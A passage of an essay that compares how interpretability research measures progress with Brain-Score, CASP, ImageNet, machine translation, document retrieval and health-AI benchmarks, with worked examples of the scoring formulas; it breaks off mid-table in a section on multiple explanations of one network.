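Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced the platform in *Brain-Score* (2018). It covers the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The first version used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while two macaques looked at 2,560 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time.

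The network processes the same images. For each recording site, a regression finds the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches the site's responses. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes fitting the weights on 90% of the images and predicting the responses to the other 10%, repeated ten times. The site's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, and the area's score is the median over its sites. Researchers usually test many layers of the network and report the best one for each area.

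Suppose a layer has two units and the regression has settled on this formula:

predicted response = 2 × unit 1 + unit 2

| Held-out image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Both columns of responses have a mean of 5. The predictions differ from it by −1, −3, 3 and 1, and the measurements by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products of the paired differences add up to 12, and the squared differences in each column add up to 20, so the correlation is 12/√(20 × 20), or 0.6.

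Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time it is shown the same image. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, the noise ceiling, by splitting the repeated recordings into two halves and correlating them:

normalised score = correlation / noise ceiling

With a ceiling of 0.8, the score in the example is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The actual figures for DenseNet-169, the best network in 2018, are similar. It scored 0.606 on IT, which is 74% of the ceiling of 0.817.

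A third score, for behaviour, measures whether the network has trouble with the same images and pairs of objects as people. The overall score in 2018 was the average of the three, without dividing by the ceilings, though later studies do divide by them. For DenseNet-169 it was (0.663 + 0.606 + 0.378)/3, or 0.549.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
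| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| CORnet-S | 74.7% | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.497 | |

AlexNet and PNASNet are 25 points apart in ImageNet accuracy but have practically equal scores on inferior temporal cortex (IT). The behavioural score accounts for 0.044 of DenseNet-169's 0.061 overall lead over AlexNet. The first leaderboard therefore ranked these networks mostly by how closely their mistakes resembled people's, and much less by how well they matched neurons.

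### Whether the scores still rise

In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Brain-Score's founders, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), hoped that it would draw engineers into modeling the brain, as the ImageNet competition had drawn them into computer vision. Their first example of success was CORnet-S, a network with four parts that correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. Three of the parts are recurrent, so they process their own output again. CORnet-S led Brain-Score in 2019, though the group that built it had also built the benchmark. When Kubilius and colleagues varied the network's circuitry, recurrence was the main predictor of both its Brain-Score and its ImageNet accuracy. This finding is more informative than a ranking because it identifies a design feature that matters.

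Schrimpf and colleagues proposed discouraging overfitting by limiting how often a team could see its test scores and by continually adding new benchmarks. The platform had three benchmarks in 2018, and *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) lists 33 for a competition held that winter. These additions make it impossible to compare overall scores from different years, so checking whether models have improved requires running old and new networks on the same recordings.

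There were already signs of a limit in the 2018 results. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score was 0.92 among networks below 70% accuracy, but there was no significant correlation above 70%.

Linsley, Feng and Serre found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that the relationship had since reversed. Among networks on Brain-Score, those with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT better up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted IT worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared hundreds of networks from a standard library with neural recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies images more accurately than people do, matched IT only as well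 as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Their third comparison used maps of the image regions that people considered useful for recognising an object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other regions, such as backgrounds. This evidence is weaker than the neural recordings, because Linsley and colleagues located the networks' regions with smoothed gradients, a kind of saliency map.

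Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, found a similar result with a different measure, which tests whether successive layers of a network correspond to successive areas of the human visual system. Across 29 networks, those that recognised images better scored lower.

Networks from a public library differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of images. They scored them on all four areas of the ventral stream and on behaviour, normalised each score by its maximum, and fitted two curves:

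neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the compute used for training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Increasing it a hundredfold, from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, raises neural alignment from 0.42 to 0.45 and behavioural alignment from 0.39 to 0.54. The neural curve cannot exceed 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

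They found a plateau, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The library includes networks trained on far larger collections from the internet, which may explain the difference. Both studies found that larger networks trained on more images no longer predict neurons' responses much better. The result is more convincing because Schrimpf helped create Brain-Score and had hoped it would produce steady progress.

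Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify images using the same regions that people found useful, and these networks predicted IT significantly better. The plateau therefore applies to current ways of training networks, and a better idea could still raise the scores, as BERT did in document retrieval.

### What a good prediction can hide

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to the leaderboard itself in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They dispute the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision, a claim based largely on how well the networks classify images and predict human errors and brain activity. A network can predict a neuron's responses while using a different mechanism from the brain's, because many properties of natural images occur together.

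Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat and a unit in a network responds to fur. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes usually come with fur, so the regression predicts the neuron well, even on held-out photographs, because they have the same correlation. An experimenter can tell the two apart with pictures of a cat-shaped vase and a fur coat. The neuron should respond to the vase and the unit to the coat.

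*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a real experiment of this kind. People and a network learned to classify objects made of several parts, and the network did about as well as people. The experimenters then swapped the positions of the parts, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their classification, but the network did not. It had apparently learned to recognise the parts, while people had learned how the parts were arranged.

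*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* therefore recommends that theorists explain experiments like this, in which researchers vary one factor to test a hypothesis, instead of competing for the best predictions. The critics quoted in *Severe testing* say such tests are scarce partly because peer review rewards studies that highlight similarities between networks and people. Vision science already has a leaderboard, so a leaderboard evidently doesn't guarantee demanding tests.

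The regression makes it easier for different mechanisms to get similar scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that networks of various designs predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some convolutional networks had high neural alignment even with untrained, random weights. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), some trained and random networks predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different components of them. Researchers could see the difference only by scoring the components separately and checking which ones another person's brain responses could predict. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses a similar human yardstick. It compares a network's pattern of alignment with different brain regions to the pattern between two brains.

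Bowers and colleagues' article was published with commentaries from other researchers. Schrimpf and several co-authors replied that the critics had rejected the leading models without offering alternatives, and had avoided the public platforms for comparing models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework for studying the full range of human cognition without neglecting individual psychological findings. A third commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), largely agreed with the criticism and added that the problem was getting worse as networks grew. It proposed changing the training data and learning methods instead of abandoning the networks.

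The demand for an alternative is reasonable when choosing which model to use, but it doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms, because the best available model may still work differently from the brain. Researchers can accept that objection and still use benchmarks. Brain-Score takes behavioural data from any visual task, so someone could add the experiment with rearranged parts.

Averaging would then hide much of the result. On a plain average of 33 benchmarks, a network that fails one completely loses at most about 3 points out of 100. If all the networks fail it, their ranking doesn't change, even though the failure may be the most important thing anyone has learned about them. Schrimpf and colleagues consider it useful to know when every model fails a benchmark, and they hope experimenters will win praise for finding such cases. But a reader would have to look at the individual scores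 to notice them.

Schrimpf and colleagues' larger disagreement with Bowers and colleagues is about the order of work. They want accurate models first and principles later, and they point out that Kepler's laws of planetary motion preceded Newton's physics by more than 80 years. An accurate model can also be useful before anyone understands it. Researchers have already used such models to design images that control the activity of chosen neurons. Control goes beyond passive prediction, but a model could pass this test too while using a different mechanism from the brain's. The 2018 paper cautions that Brain-Score can show that one model is better than another, but not yet why.

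### A chip that engineers understand

Nobody can check an explanation of the brain against the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record everything and run any experiment they liked, so if the methods failed, a shortage of data could not be the reason.

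One method imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what its loss disrupts. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked which games still ran. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to that game. A neuroscientist relying on this method might have wrongly concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

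They also looked for tuning, the tendency of a neuron to respond to a particular feature. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors were not directly involved in setting it.

The methods found real patterns but missed how the chip is organised, with transistors forming logic gates, gates forming larger units such as adders, and these units carrying out the program's instructions. The lesion results are a warning for interpretability, where researchers also disable components to find out what they do. A "Donkey Kong transistor" would do very well on the circuit score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed, because removing it damages only one task.

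A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. It has little redundancy, whereas brains often keep working after damage, so a lesion may mean something different in each. But a researcher who trusts a method on the brain should be able to explain why it failed on the simpler chip. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems with known workings before applying them to unknown ones, and interpretability researchers now do this with Tracr and InterpBench.

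### Predicting proteins and explaining how they fold

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a biology contest, measured a much larger advance than Brain-Score has, on a question with a clearer answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Every two years, CASP's organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out or are about to. The structures are not yet public, and teams have three weeks to predict them, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. CASP is a common task with a hidden test set, and experiments supply the ground truth.

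The main score, GDT_TS, compares the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the measured structure. After superimposing the two structures, the scorer counts the atoms that lie within four distances of their correct places, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

GDT_TS = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) / 4

If the percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. A score around 20 means that the prediction is largely random.

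At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold2's standardised score was two to three times those of the next-best groups, even though those groups had also improved a great deal.

GDT_TS compares finished structures, so a team can score 100 without knowing any of the steps by which a chain folds. AlphaFold2 outputs a structure, not a folding process. Earlier progress also relied little on physics. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, attempts to include physical forces did well on some small proteins but did not scale to larger ones, and the main tool was a statistical search for evolutionary relatives, which tend to have the same fold.

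AlphaFold may nevertheless have learned something about the physics. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, researchers gave it candidate structures from other CASP14 entrants but withheld the evolutionary data from related proteins. It identified the good candidates better than any method entered in that year's contest for judging structures. It can apparently recognise a plausible shape without evolutionary data, but it still needs that data, or another source of good candidates, to find the shape. How a chain folds into that shape, including the order in which its parts come together, remains an open question.

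## Which comparisons between fields are fair

CASP's judges score predicted protein structures, whereas interpretability researchers have to score explanations. The seven cases differ in what is scored and in several other ways.

| Case | What people score | Ground truth | Check on the metric | Baselines | Main source of gains | Progress shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A system | Human labels, some wrong | New test sets and new labels | Strong designs, often with outdated training recipes | Algorithms and compute about equally, plus some data | Score progress; additive gains within one design; retained designs |
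| Machine translation | A system | No single right answer | Human judges, every year | Stronger over the 2010s | Recently, general language models | Score progress in a loose sense, since the test texts change every year |
| Document retrieval | A system | Assessors' judgements, incomplete | Second assessors; experiments with users | Weak for two decades | Pretrained language models | Retained methods; little score progress before 2019 |
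| Saliency maps | An explanation | None for real networks | Other metrics, which disagree | Random pixels and edge detectors, which often win | Partly the shape of the removed regions | Retained tests and warnings |
| Sparse autoencoders and neurons | An explanation, or its usefulness | None | Tests of usefulness, from 2025 | Mostly other SAEs until 2025 | New SAE designs | Score progress on the trade-off curve; a retained observation |
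| Circuits and planted behaviours | An explanation (MIB) or a discovery (AuditBench) | Only for planted circuits and behaviours | Networks with known circuits | Good earlier methods; ordinary chat | Combined methods; training on the metric | Score progress; some additive gains |
| Brain-Score | A model of the brain | Neural recordings, but no known mechanism | Controlled experiments | Many networks, some untrained | Better image classifiers, up to a point | Score progress, then a plateau |

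In the first three rows, people score a system's output (a label, a translation or a search result), and a person can usually tell whether it is right. In the other four, they mostly score an explanation or a model that stands in for one, and nobody knows the right answer unless someone planted it.

A comparison between fields is fair only if their scores measure the same kind of thing, so it is unfair to compare improvements in translation quality with improvements in circuit faithfulness. Brain-Score is a closer match for interpretability because vision scientists are also looking for an explanation.

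### Typical work with typical work

Orgad and colleagues cite ImageNet when they describe how mainstream machine learning matured, but most benchmarks have a much less impressive history. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers with Code. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from at least three points in time.

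They then grouped the curves of best scores by shape, using only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. Of 1,079 curves, 460 (43%) rose more or less steadily, 378 (35%) levelled off early, and 241 (22%) stayed fairly flat until a late jump. Their example of steady growth is the often-cited ImageNet curve, but fewer than half of the curves have that shape, even among benchmarks that people kept using.

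These figures have two weaknesses. Papers with Code didn't record every result, so some benchmarks that look neglected may have had users. A curve can also level off because researchers have solved the task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, makes this point about benchmarks that were valid to begin with.

Comparing ImageNet with an average interpretability paper sets one field's best case against another's ordinary output. ImageNet's counterpart in interpretability would be something like the induction circuit. A fair comparison for an average interpretability paper is a benchmark that a couple of groups tried and then dropped.

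### Methods apart from computing power

Leaderboard scores don't show how much of a gain came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu credit the early ImageNet gains mostly to algorithms, and the later gains depended more on compute, but both look the same on a graph of scores.

In language modelling it is even harder to separate the two, because some methods help more when researchers spend more on training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measure a method's advantage as

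efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same result

Researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one, and they estimate a gain of about 77 at the amounts of compute used for research in 2017.

Suppose the new design's gain over the old method equals the fourth root of the old method's compute, so that it is 10 at 10⁴ units of compute, 100 at 10⁸ and 1,000 at 10¹². If a field switched to the new design once and afterwards only bought bigger computers, its algorithms would seem to improve a hundredfold between 10⁴ and 10¹² units, even though it was still using the same design.

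Gundlach and colleagues think much of the real history looks like this. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 by 2023 and attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers and 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data. Since gains multiply, they compare logarithms:

share = log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 88%

Both changes matter more at larger scales. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation.

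In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain. All the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so gains also shrink in combination outside document retrieval.

Benchmark scores have risen partly because of more compute, so it would be unfair to credit benchmark-driven research with the whole rise and then ask why interpretability has no comparable one. More compute lets interpretability researchers train larger SAEs, but it also gives them larger models to explain.

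### The same scrutiny for both fields

Other areas of machine learning have had disappointments like interpretability's SAE results of 2025. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that examine how machine learning researchers evaluate their methods. Simple or older methods had matched or beaten newer ones in recommender systems, reinforcement learning, graph learning, 3D reconstruction, retrieval and several other areas.

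They divide the failures into two kinds. Internal validity is about whether the new method really did better on a single benchmark. In one example, from reinforcement learning, the best of three implementations of the same algorithm scored nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, and the next best scored 500. A researcher could have produced a large apparent gain just by choosing a weaker implementation as the baseline.

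External validity is whether a gain on one benchmark carries over to other datasets or to real use. Liao and colleagues describe a network that seemed good at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images contained a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the network had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% on images without a drain, which are the clinically relevant ones.

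We can't tell from the review how common such failures are, because its sources are papers by researchers who were looking for them. But it does show that a field's record depends on whether anyone has looked. In deep metric learning, where networks learn to place similar items close together, most of the apparent progress disappeared once researchers gave every method the same underlying network and tuning budget. It would be unfair to compare SAEs after their 2025 tests with the published gains of a field that nobody has checked in this way.

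### An equally wide choice of tasks

Different saliency metrics rank the same methods differently, while the ranking of ImageNet models stays largely the same on new images. This comparison unfairly favors vision, because the new images still test the same skill, classifying photographs.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method can seem superior because the community happened to settle on tasks that suit it. SuperGLUE, for example, ranks language models by their average score on eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues recomputed the ranking of about 55 models for every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

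They also examined VTAB, a vision benchmark whose 19 tasks include recognising pets, finding tumours in microscope images and counting objects in a scene. They compared 32 models using a rank correlation:

rank correlation = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. If there are no ties, about 80% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. For some tasks the correlation was negative, so models that did well on them tended to do badly overall.

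These are hard tests of whether rankings are stable, since many of the language models were close variants of one another and small differences could reorder them. But they are the right results to compare with the disagreements in interpretability, which also arise when researchers change what they measure. Interpretability would probably still look worse, because a saliency method can rank first on one metric and last on another.

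Recommender systems may be the nearest comparison for saliency maps. Researchers in that field share some datasets but have no standard way to split them and no agreed metric. Dehghani and colleagues mention a case where the same methods ranked differently under a different metric. They warn that researchers in such a field can choose a set-up that suits their method, perhaps without realising it.

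### A changing object of study

ImageNet's validation images have stayed the same for over a decade, but interpretability researchers study trained models, which companies replace every few months. Someone who ignored this difference would compare ResNet-50, which researchers still used as a baseline after six years, with a circuit in GPT-2 and conclude that interpretability researchers forget their results. The account of the circuit may have been correct, but few people still care about GPT-2.

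Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) caution in *From Insights to Actions* that their findings about interpretability could look completely different in a period when other models are popular. They advise researchers to look for general truths about architectures and behaviours instead of results about one model.

The arrival of new models only partly excuses slow cumulative progress in interpretability, because some of the models it studies have stayed the same. GPT-2 has not changed, and the MIB benchmark tests every method on the same four models. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and a new explanation of its neuron that responds to both cats and cars still appeared in 2026.

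### Interpretability and its neighbours

Mosbach and colleagues avoided several of these problems by comparing interpretability with other work from the same conferences and years. They collected every paper presented from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted 556 papers from the citation data by theme.

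They needed a measure that a few famous papers could not dominate, so they used the citation success index:

index = pairs in which the paper from group A has more citations / all pairs with one paper from each group

Suppose group A's papers have 5, 10 and 30 citations and group B's have 2, 8 and 200. Group B has the higher average, 70 against 15, but group A's paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so group A's index is 56%. In 2023 an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

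Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields, though this was also true of many other topics. Mosbach and colleagues looked more closely at papers outside interpretability that a search engine for research had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

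The survey supports the same conclusion. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called interpretability important, and most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it but still possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may have the average paper in mind while outsiders mostly know the famous ones, but they don't settle which kind of paper should count.

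The study comes closer than any leaderboard to measuring retained results, but it has serious limits:

- "Interpretability and analysis" covers any paper that tries to understand how language systems behave, including datasets for measuring stereotypes. The figures therefore say less about circuits and SAEs.
- The starting set leaves out the large machine learning conferences and blog posts, where much of the work on circuits and SAEs appeared.
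- A classifier guessed the subfield of most papers. On two additional sets of papers with known subfields, it was right 78% and 88% of the time.
- The survey may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only five were full professors.

A citation also shows only that somebody found a result worth mentioning. Researchers cited superposition for years before Cammarata withdrew the example that made it famous.

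### Shared hospital data without comparable studies

Researchers who predict what will happen to hospital patients work with shared data, clear tasks and simple scores. Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020) examined this field's progress in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*. The only benchmark they found with enough comparable follow-up studies uses intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database. One of the benchmark's four tasks is to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient will die.

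About 190 papers had cited this benchmark, but only 19 used its exact set-up. Some of the others only mentioned it, and many changed the patients, the train-test split, or the task definition. Another benchmark built on the same database had about 80 citations, but it offered six sets of input features and eight definitions of mortality, so hardly any two studies used the same set-up.

In the comparable studies, the best scores showed no significant upward trend on any task over three years. For predicting deaths, the usual score is the probability that a patient who died received a higher risk estimate than one who survived. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, averaged 0.834 on this task and an LSTM, a type of neural network, averaged 0.850, which was not a significant difference. The neural networks did slightly better on two of the other tasks.

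Bellamy and colleagues compare these flat scores with ImageNet, where top-1 accuracy rose from 50.9% to 88.5% in about ten years. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ImageNet period is three times as long and people can label a photograph correctly, while no doctor can say for certain which patients will die. The clinical models may already be close to the best possible score, as Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge.

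Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, made a better comparison by rebuilding 12 models from the past decade in a common framework rather than collecting published scores. They used an AI coding agent to work on each model, with the same template, tests and human review. They then ran the models on intensive-care records from two databases. For each database, they used ten tasks that experts had designed and ten that a computer had generated at random, such as predicting whether a given event would appear in a patient's record within a given time.

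The models' average rankings agreed on 76% to 92% of pairs of models between groups of tasks. Even rankings on the random tasks predicted the order on the expert tasks well. On individual expert tasks, however, about one comparison in six went against the overall order, so the model that ranked highest overall might not be the best for a particular task.

Newer models did not consistently beat older ones. The winner in every group used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees and was available for roughly the whole decade. Its advantage came from a newer way of turning the records into features, which produced almost six million of them on the larger database. An earlier model of the same type, with a small set of features that clinicians would recognise, did much worse. This progress was in the features, so a graph of network designs by year would have missed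 it.

These results come from only two databases, and Pollet and McDermott did not repeat the training with different random seeds. They also did not consult the original developers, so some models may have done badly because of mistakes in rebuilding them. Even so, the study shows that researchers can later make comparisons that are missing from their field's literature. Interpretability researchers could rebuild their older methods in the same way, putting equal effort into each.

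### Which comparison for which question

ImageNet alone is a poor guide to what shared tests do for a field. The comparison should also include document retrieval and health AI, which both had shared data for years but improved little. Machine translation is more useful than ImageNet for anyone designing a metric for explanations, because its researchers regularly tested their metrics against something else. Brain-Score is the best comparison for judging what a leaderboard does to a science that aims to explain, and whether such a science should have one.

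Comparing interpretability with neighbouring subfields, as Mosbach and colleagues did, is a fair way to judge whether other researchers use its findings. Testing whether interpretability methods are improving requires only a comparison of old methods, new methods and simple baselines on the same models, which AxBench supplied for steering.

### Whether interpretability is simply younger

All these comparisons may be premature because interpretability is a young field. Dehghani and colleagues list youth as one reason why some problems have no standard benchmark, although they also list the lack of any effort to agree on one. Machine translation research was decades old when BLEU was introduced. MIB dates from 2025, and it is too early to judge how much progress will accumulate on it. When the ImageNet competition was the same age, AlexNet had not yet appeared.

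Scores often rise fastest on new benchmarks, as they did on SQuAD 2.0 and on the web search task in document retrieval, so youth is a poor explanation for little progress in scores.

The field's youth doesn't explain the disagreement over metrics very well either. Saliency research is the older branch, but its researchers still can't agree on a metric, while the people who built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) settled on a trade-off curve almost at once. Both branches lack ground truth, and more time won't provide it.

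The objection would gain support if rankings on MIB became more stable as researchers added models and tasks. If the rankings keep changing with the metric, as they did in 2025 and 2026, age is probably not the main problem.

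## Whether an explanatory science should accumulate the way benchmarks do

If interpretability researchers settled on one benchmark and the scores rose every year, someone would still have to show that the researchers understood neural networks better as a result. Supporters of benchmarks reply that, without scores, a field can't tell its good methods from its bad ones. Critics worry that a fixed test favours the methods that predict best, whereas interpretability is supposed to explain.

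### The case for keeping score

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the supporters' case in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Orgad and colleagues cite him for the view that weak evaluation hinders progress towards practical tools. The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports this view. For a year, researchers mainly compared SAEs with one another and not with prompting, a habit Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve".

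AI research as a whole once worked without benchmarks. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct its history from interviews, archives and computational analysis. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, AI researchers had large grants, little oversight and many rival theories. They judged one another's work through peer review and theoretical debate, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. The rival camps settled few of their disagreements, and disappointed funders withdrew. Benchmarks then introduced formal evaluation, which measures one or a few qualities and gives immediate results. Koch and Peterson criticize benchmarks and dislike much of what followed, but they conclude that AI's most dramatic progress came after this change and largely because of it.

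Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to adopt its own standard, actionability. Work is actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. It is more concrete the more precisely it describes the action to take, and more validated the better someone has tested that action. Claiming that results "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while specifying an edit to a model and measuring the effect scores high.

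For methods that change a model, Orgad and colleagues propose four criteria:

- The method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.
- It should identify parts that really cause the behaviour. Someone who claims to have found where a model compares two items while sorting a list should be able to make it swap those two.
- The finding should carry over to other random seeds, architectures and model sizes.
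- The change should leave unrelated behaviour alone.

Explanations for users need different tests, such as whether doctors make better decisions with them. Actionability is a hard standard to meet, even for people who support it. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

Most of these criteria could become scores on a benchmark, but some of the proposal's best examples did not come from one. Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads with directly influencing the design of Mamba, a language model architecture that competes with the transformer. The 2021 account of key-value memories led to methods for editing facts, but they rate it low on both concreteness and validation, so a reviewer who applied the standard strictly would have rejected it.

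Orgad and colleagues allow for exploratory work. They say they do not disagree with David Bau, an interpretability researcher who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. They ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. This is sensible, but it gives a reviewer no way to distinguish an exploratory paper that deserves patience from one that will never lead to anything useful.

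### When a false model predicts better

The statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the best model for prediction can differ from the best model for explanation. The reason lies in how prediction errors arise:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the error nobody can predict. Bias is the error from using the wrong model, and variance is the error from estimating the model with limited data. Suppose a true model includes two causes of a disease, and a simpler model leaves out the weaker one.

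| | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, small sample | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Simpler model, small sample | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| True model, ten times the data | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Simpler model, ten times the data | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

With the small sample, a leaderboard would rank the false model first, even though a doctor who relied on that model would overlook a real cause.

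Other sciences face the same choice. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that, since 2015, the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four domains it studied. The use of linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate the effect of each variable, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. These counts only track which tools scientists use, so they don't show that scientists now explain less.

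*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "prediction". In machine learning, a prediction is a model's output for a given input. In science, it is a statement about what should happen under specified conditions if a theory is right, so a failed prediction counts against the theory.

One example is a model that translates English into Spanish and makes "the doctor" masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If all doctors in the training set were men and all men were doctors, the neuron could be detecting doctors or men, and both explanations would fit every sentence in the set. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, because it is then inferring gender from profession, but there may be nothing wrong if the neuron detects men. A sentence about a male nurse would show which explanation is right,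 because only a neuron that detects men should respond to it.

Both explanations would get full marks on a benchmark built from sentences like those in the training set, but not on one that included the nurse example. The conflict between predicting and explaining therefore depends largely on which cases the organisers choose. Brain-Score has the same weakness when it uses only natural images.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards:

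| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks built to reason through concepts that experts have named. "Attention" means using a model's attention weights as an explanation. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and two of the people behind them, Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez, also co-wrote the actionability proposal. Some evidence supports the low mark for SAEs. In one case, researchers ran a model on chats and found a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

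### Several explanations for one network

A harder problem for a leaderboard is that a network may have more than one good explanation. Take a network with two components, a and b. Each copies the input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Three people explain the network differently, and each explanation implies what should happen when x is 1:

| Experiment | Actual output | "Only a matters" | "Only b matters" | "Either is enough" |
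|---|---|---|---|---|
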